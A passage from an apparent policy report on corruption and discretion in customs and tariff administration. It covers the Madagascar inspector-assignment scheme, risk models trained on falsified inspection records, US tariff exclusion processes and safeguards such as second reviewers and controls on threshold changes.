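Fewer prosecutions could mean less corruption or less success in finding it. The fall in under-reporting makes the first explanation more likely, though better records might have reduced under-reporting even if officers were no more honest. Switching between ports also inflates the difference between them. If $100 million of imports moves from an unreformed port to a reformed one, the gap grows by $200 million even though the country's total imports stay the same.

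In municipalities linked to reformed offices, sales rose by 5.2% for manufacturers that imported and fell by 3.9% for those that did not. Total sales would therefore rise only where importers initially accounted for more than about 43% of them. In the published version, *The costs of bureaucracy and corruption at customs* (2023), the effects are concentrated in small and medium-sized firms, which seem to have suffered most from the old procedures. This is good evidence that computerised filing can help smaller importers, but weaker evidence of what happens once every port has computers, as Madagascar's main port already did when researchers studied it.

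### Steered declarations in Madagascar

At the port of Toamasina, software was supposed to assign each new declaration to whichever inspector on duty had the fewest cases waiting. Fast inspectors would therefore get more cases than slow ones, but no inspector should have received an unusually large share of any one broker's cases.

*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether some inspectors handled particular brokers' declarations more often than random assignment would predict, using records from January 2015 to November 2017. For each half-year, the researchers compared each inspector's share of all declarations with the inspector's share of each broker's declarations. The average broker filed 173 declarations per half-year. If an inspector handled 8% of the port's declarations, about 14 of that broker's should have gone to that inspector, and 40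 would be almost impossible by chance. The researchers simulated random assignment thousands of times and flagged only the inspector-broker pairs that occurred far more often than the simulations predicted.

The researchers flagged about 10% of declarations. A second method, which allowed for differences in products and in inspectors' working days, gave nearly the same figure. They also ran the test on untaxed imports and on trusted traders' goods that nobody inspects, where there is little reason to pay for a particular inspector. It flagged none of the untaxed imports and 1% of the trusted traders' goods.

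The flagged declarations tended to carry higher tax rates, higher risk scores and lower prices, so they deserved more scrutiny than others but received less. When an inspector's share of a broker's cases exceeded the expected share by ten percentage points, the inspector cleared that broker's goods about four hours faster and was 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average rate of 8%. Familiarity between inspector and broker, heavy workloads and specialisation in certain goods did not explain the pattern.

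Chalendard and colleagues never observed a bribe, but an outside auditor found that someone was using the computer system's administrator account several times a day, when a few times a year is normal. The auditor also noticed long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who would not normally deal with customers. Face-to-face bargaining had apparently moved to that office.

The researchers estimate that without the scheme, flagged declarations would have brought in 26% more tax and the port as a whole would have collected 3% more. These figures depend on how well the prices reported by exporting countries reflect the goods' actual value. They also leave out bribes to inspectors whom the software had chosen at random, so the full cost of corruption was probably higher. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the loss.

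Managers could easily have mistaken the corrupt inspectors for their best staff, because the scheme gave them the most valuable cases. Flagged declarations brought in an average of $11,423 in tax, compared with $10,446 for all declarations. An office that rewards inspectors for the tax they collect may therefore reward those who let the most go uncollected.

### An outside body takes over assignment

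After seeing an early version of the research, the head of Madagascar's customs service suspended the head of IT, and the service punished several inspectors. In November 2017, the service gave GasyNet, the partnership that already produced the risk scores, the job of assigning declarations to inspectors. GasyNet assigned them at random with its own software, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. Tax revenue per declaration rose over the first few months.

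About four months after the handover, the pairings returned. Customs' own system still had to notify GasyNet of each new declaration, and IT staff had found a way to switch the notifications off for short periods. They withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or about 7%. Many of these were honest, because the switch affected everything filed at the time. But the withheld declarations went disproportionately to inspectors the same brokers had favoured before the reform, and the early revenue gain did not last.

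Among the declarations that GasyNet did assign, suspicious pairings remained rare except during a period of strikes, when few inspectors were working. Random assignment therefore worked when customs staff let it operate. GasyNet uncovered the trick by comparing its list with the list of goods that had cleared customs, and better IT infrastructure eventually stopped it.

A stricter design would prevent customs from releasing goods until the declaration carries a code from the outside body. Switching off the notifications would then delay the broker's goods instead of sending them to a friendly inspector. The outside body should also choose the replacement when an inspector is absent. At Toamasina, the port manager reassigned 6% of declarations by hand, and those reassignments made the suspicious pairings more common.

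A drawback of random assignment is that it ignores what a manager may know, such as that only one inspector on duty understands turbines. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (2026), a field experiment in Peru, studies this trade-off by distinguishing tools that replace officials' discretion from tools that support it. Customs can keep some of the benefit of the manager's knowledge by drawing inspectors at random from specialist groups like India's.

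### Models that learn from past favours

A risk model trained on Toamasina's records could continue the favours without anyone paying for them. Suppose two brokers each file 1,000 declarations, 100 of them false. Honest inspectors catch 80 of the first broker's frauds, while a bribed inspector records only 10 of the second's. From these records, the model estimates a fraud rate of 8% for the first broker and 1% for the second. It then sends the second broker's goods through the green channel, even after the service has dismissed the bribed inspector.

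Officers who inspect goods and enter false results create a different problem from the usual selective labels, where uninspected goods have no recorded result. More inspections by the same officers would not help. The administration could exclude results from suspicious pairings of officers and brokers when it trains the model, and have other officers recheck a random sample of each broker's clean results.

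A model might still reduce corruption if it flags cases that a bribed inspector would rather overlook. In Paraguay, a randomised trial is testing a machine-learning model that predicts import tax evasion, according to IGC's *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning*. The IGC lists the project as running from February 2025 to September 2026. Its results should be more informative about current software than the Colombian study.

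### American tariff exclusions

Favours are harder to detect in decisions on firms' requests, because there is often no correct answer to compare the decision with. In 2018, the United States began imposing extra tariffs on Chinese goods, and firms could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exclude particular products. By the end of 2020, exclusions had saved importers about $14 billion, according to GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2021). USTR received about 53,000 requests and denied 87% of them.

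From 2019, firms applied through an online portal, but people still judged each request. They weighed five factors, including whether the product was available outside China and whether the tariff would cause "severe economic harm". No single factor was decisive. USTR never defined severe economic harm, although the main reason it denied requests was that firms had failed to show it.

Suppose the scooter firm spends $480,000 a year on Chinese motor controllers and pays an extra 25% tariff. The tariff costs it $120,000, or 4% of its $3 million in revenue. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether that is severe or a normal business cost, and USTR's training materials gave no percentage for deciding.

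GAO examined 16 randomly chosen USTR case files. In one, USTR's general counsel reversed a recommendation to deny the request, and the file contained no reason for the change. In two others, staff checked whether they had treated a company's requests consistently only after the general counsel had made a recommendation. USTR told firms the main reason for a denial but gave no reason for an approval. Sixteen files are too few to show how common such lapses were, but USTR accepted GAO's recommendation to document its procedures fully.

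*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) looked for political influence on exemption decisions. The magazine Reason reports that the study covered 7,015 applications, of which USTR approved 1,022. Firms that had donated to the president's party were more likely to win approval, and firms that had donated to the opposition were less likely to.

Lobbying can help officials by giving them information, so its influence is not always improper. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) models lobbying over tariff suspensions passed by Congress as a way for firms to tell legislators how much a tariff is worth to them. But this doesn't explain the penalty for opposition donors well, since donating to the other party doesn't weaken a firm's evidence about its supplies. Fotak and colleagues conclude that politicians and firms were exchanging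 favours. However, firms choose whom to support, so an unmeasured difference between the two groups of donors could explain part of the gap.

In its summary of the research, the Cato Institute notes that applications meeting the stated criteria also did better. The criteria therefore seem to have limited political favouritism without preventing it. The institute also notes that the findings cover only one administration. The study can't show who in the agency favoured the donors, and the missing reasons make it harder for anyone else to find out.

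An approved exclusion applied to every importer of the product, which should have made favours less valuable because a donor's competitors would benefit too. But staff wrote narrow product descriptions that could include size and weight, and a narrow enough description might cover only one firm's goods.

### From individual requests to lists

The US Department of Commerce ran a separate exclusion process for the steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018. According to GAO, it took about 45 days to decide requests that nobody opposed, half as long as it had announced. In December 2020, Commerce introduced standing approvals for 123 product descriptions, so importers whose goods matched one no longer had to apply.

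Standing approvals remove the wait and give officials no individual case to favour. Small firms probably gain most, since they can use an approval without paying a lawyer to write a request. But the officials who draw up the list still have discretion, and a mistake in the list affects every shipment of the product until someone corrects it. Commerce later withdrew some of the approvals.

Both arrangements for metals ended in early 2025, when President Trump closed the process to new requests and cancelled the standing approvals. Commerce then opened a process in which American producers could ask it to extend the tariffs to more products made of steel or aluminium. Importers could no longer apply for relief and had to argue against these additions. For Chinese goods, USTR had let most exclusions expire, and in November 2025 it extended the remaining 178 as a group for about a year. These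 changes moved discretion from decisions about individual firms to decisions about whole product lists. Those decisions are easier to scrutinise because they are fewer and more public, but lobbyists have more to gain from each one.

### What officials know that the data lack

The case for keeping discretion is that officials have useful information that is never recorded in a database, as Bachas and colleagues' results from Senegal suggest.

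*Government Decentralization Under Changing State Capacity* (Dal Bo, Finan and colleagues, 2018) examines a programme to monitor agricultural advisers in Paraguay. Supervisors gave priority to the advisers who would respond most to monitoring, so they knew something useful about their staff. The value of this knowledge depended on how many advisers the programme would cover and how sophisticated the central decision-maker was. A customs service gains little from an officer's sense of where to look first if it can inspect nearly everything, or if its model already contains most of what the officer knows.

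Officials differ in how well they use what they know. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, describes a comparison between judges who made better decisions and judges who made worse ones. When researchers added details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, to a model's data, the model predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the worse judges' less accurately. The better judges seem to have relied on facts that the original data left out. But the added details also included race, so the result doesn't show that every extra fact they used was proper.

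Inspectors who see the same thing can also reach different conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (2025) cites a study in which pairs of health inspectors submitted independent reports and disagreed 60% of the time. It also cites a study in which some nuclear inspectors found violations at fewer than 10% of the reactors they visited and others at more than 60%. Differences that large can't all reflect useful local knowledge.

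Detailed rules reduce such differences but can become absurd. The same paper describes New York health inspectors who have to count rodent droppings, because a restaurant gets six violation points for 30 droppings and seven for 31. Firms can also restructure to satisfy a rule. If USTR had defined severe harm as a tariff cost above 5% of revenue, the scooter firm would have missed the threshold at 4%. It could then have moved the imports to a subsidiary with $2 million in revenue, where the same $120,000 tariff cost would be 6% of revenue.

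An official with discretion could see through the subsidiary, but could also approve a donor's request at 1%. The sensible compromise is to let officials depart from a rule when they can cite a fact that the rule ignores and that someone else can check. For the scooter firm, that might be the only other supplier's written refusal to sell to it.

### Second signatures

USTR's process could involve up to seven reviews of one request before officials at other agencies saw it. The Trade Representative made the final decision, but officials told GAO that this last review never changed a recommendation.

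The Trade Representative received 4,416 denials for approval in one memorandum. The review usually took between one and four days. Even working on nothing else for four eight-hour days, the Trade Representative would have had 26 seconds for each denial. The earlier reviewers spent more time, but the second saw what the first had recommended, so the two judgements were not independent.

The second person can also be part of the scheme, as Toamasina's port manager seems to have been. Politics can have a similar effect if one party appointed both the officer and the supervisor. In *Patronage Hierarchies, Corruption, and Tax Collection*, Duarte uses about 300,000 shipments that Paraguayan customs inspected to measure how state performance changes when several layers of the bureaucracy contain political appointees, which studies of a single layer would miss.

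A second reviewer therefore has to come from outside the officer's chain of command, as well as judge independently. An office can't provide such a reviewer for 53,000 requests, but it could for the few hundred with the most money at stake and a random sample of the rest.

### Published criteria

Publishing criteria does little to limit discretion if officials can weigh them however they like. USTR published its five factors, but a firm still couldn't tell whether it qualified. A published threshold would have let rejected firms show that a competitor with a weaker case had succeeded.

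Clear rules may also discourage cheating. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), participants could earn more by lying, but a person or a machine might check their reports. Participants told bigger lies when the checker was a machine and the rules for checking were vague. When the rules were clear, the type of checker made no meaningful difference. Importers have more money at stake and more experience of being checked than laboratory volunteers, so the effect in customs could be smaller or larger.

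For exemptions, an administration should therefore publish the criteria and thresholds, and accept that some traders will game them. For inspections, where exact thresholds have to stay secret, it can still tell traders that any consignment may be checked at random, what the penalties are, and what evidence will settle a dispute over price.

### Reasons for leniency

Corrupt officials usually do favours by being lenient. Toamasina's corrupt inspectors recorded too little fraud, and the donors in the American study received approvals. Yet USTR explained only its denials. To catch favouritism, an administration needs officials to give a written reason when they grant a valuable exemption or clear goods that the system flagged as high-risk.

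As with the EU's "comply or explain" rule, busy officers will tend to avoid whichever decision takes more explaining. An office can therefore ask for equally detailed reasons whichever way an officer decides in cases above a certain value, and for no reasons in cases below it.

### Control over the settings

Separating the people who set thresholds from those who decide cases is sensible, but none of these studies compares offices that do this with offices that don't. Toamasina already had such a separation, since IT staff ran the assignment software and inspectors judged the declarations, but the two groups apparently colluded. A broker needed help from both because of the separation, which probably raised the price of the scheme without stopping it.

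Temporary changes to review settings are the main danger. Suppose people review every consignment with more than $10,000 of duty. A manager raises the limit to $12,000 at 2 p.m., a friend's container with $11,000 of duty goes through at 2:10, and the manager restores the limit at 2:15. No officer has overridden anything, and the settings look normal the next day. Toamasina's IT staff used much the same method when they switched off the notifications to GasyNet.

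An administration can guard against this by requiring two approvals for each change to a threshold, an assignment rule or a notification, one of them from an outside body such as the national audit office. It should also delay routine changes until the following week, so that nobody can adjust a limit for a container already at the port. Emergency changes, for instance after a warning about a dangerous product, could take effect at once if they only add checks.
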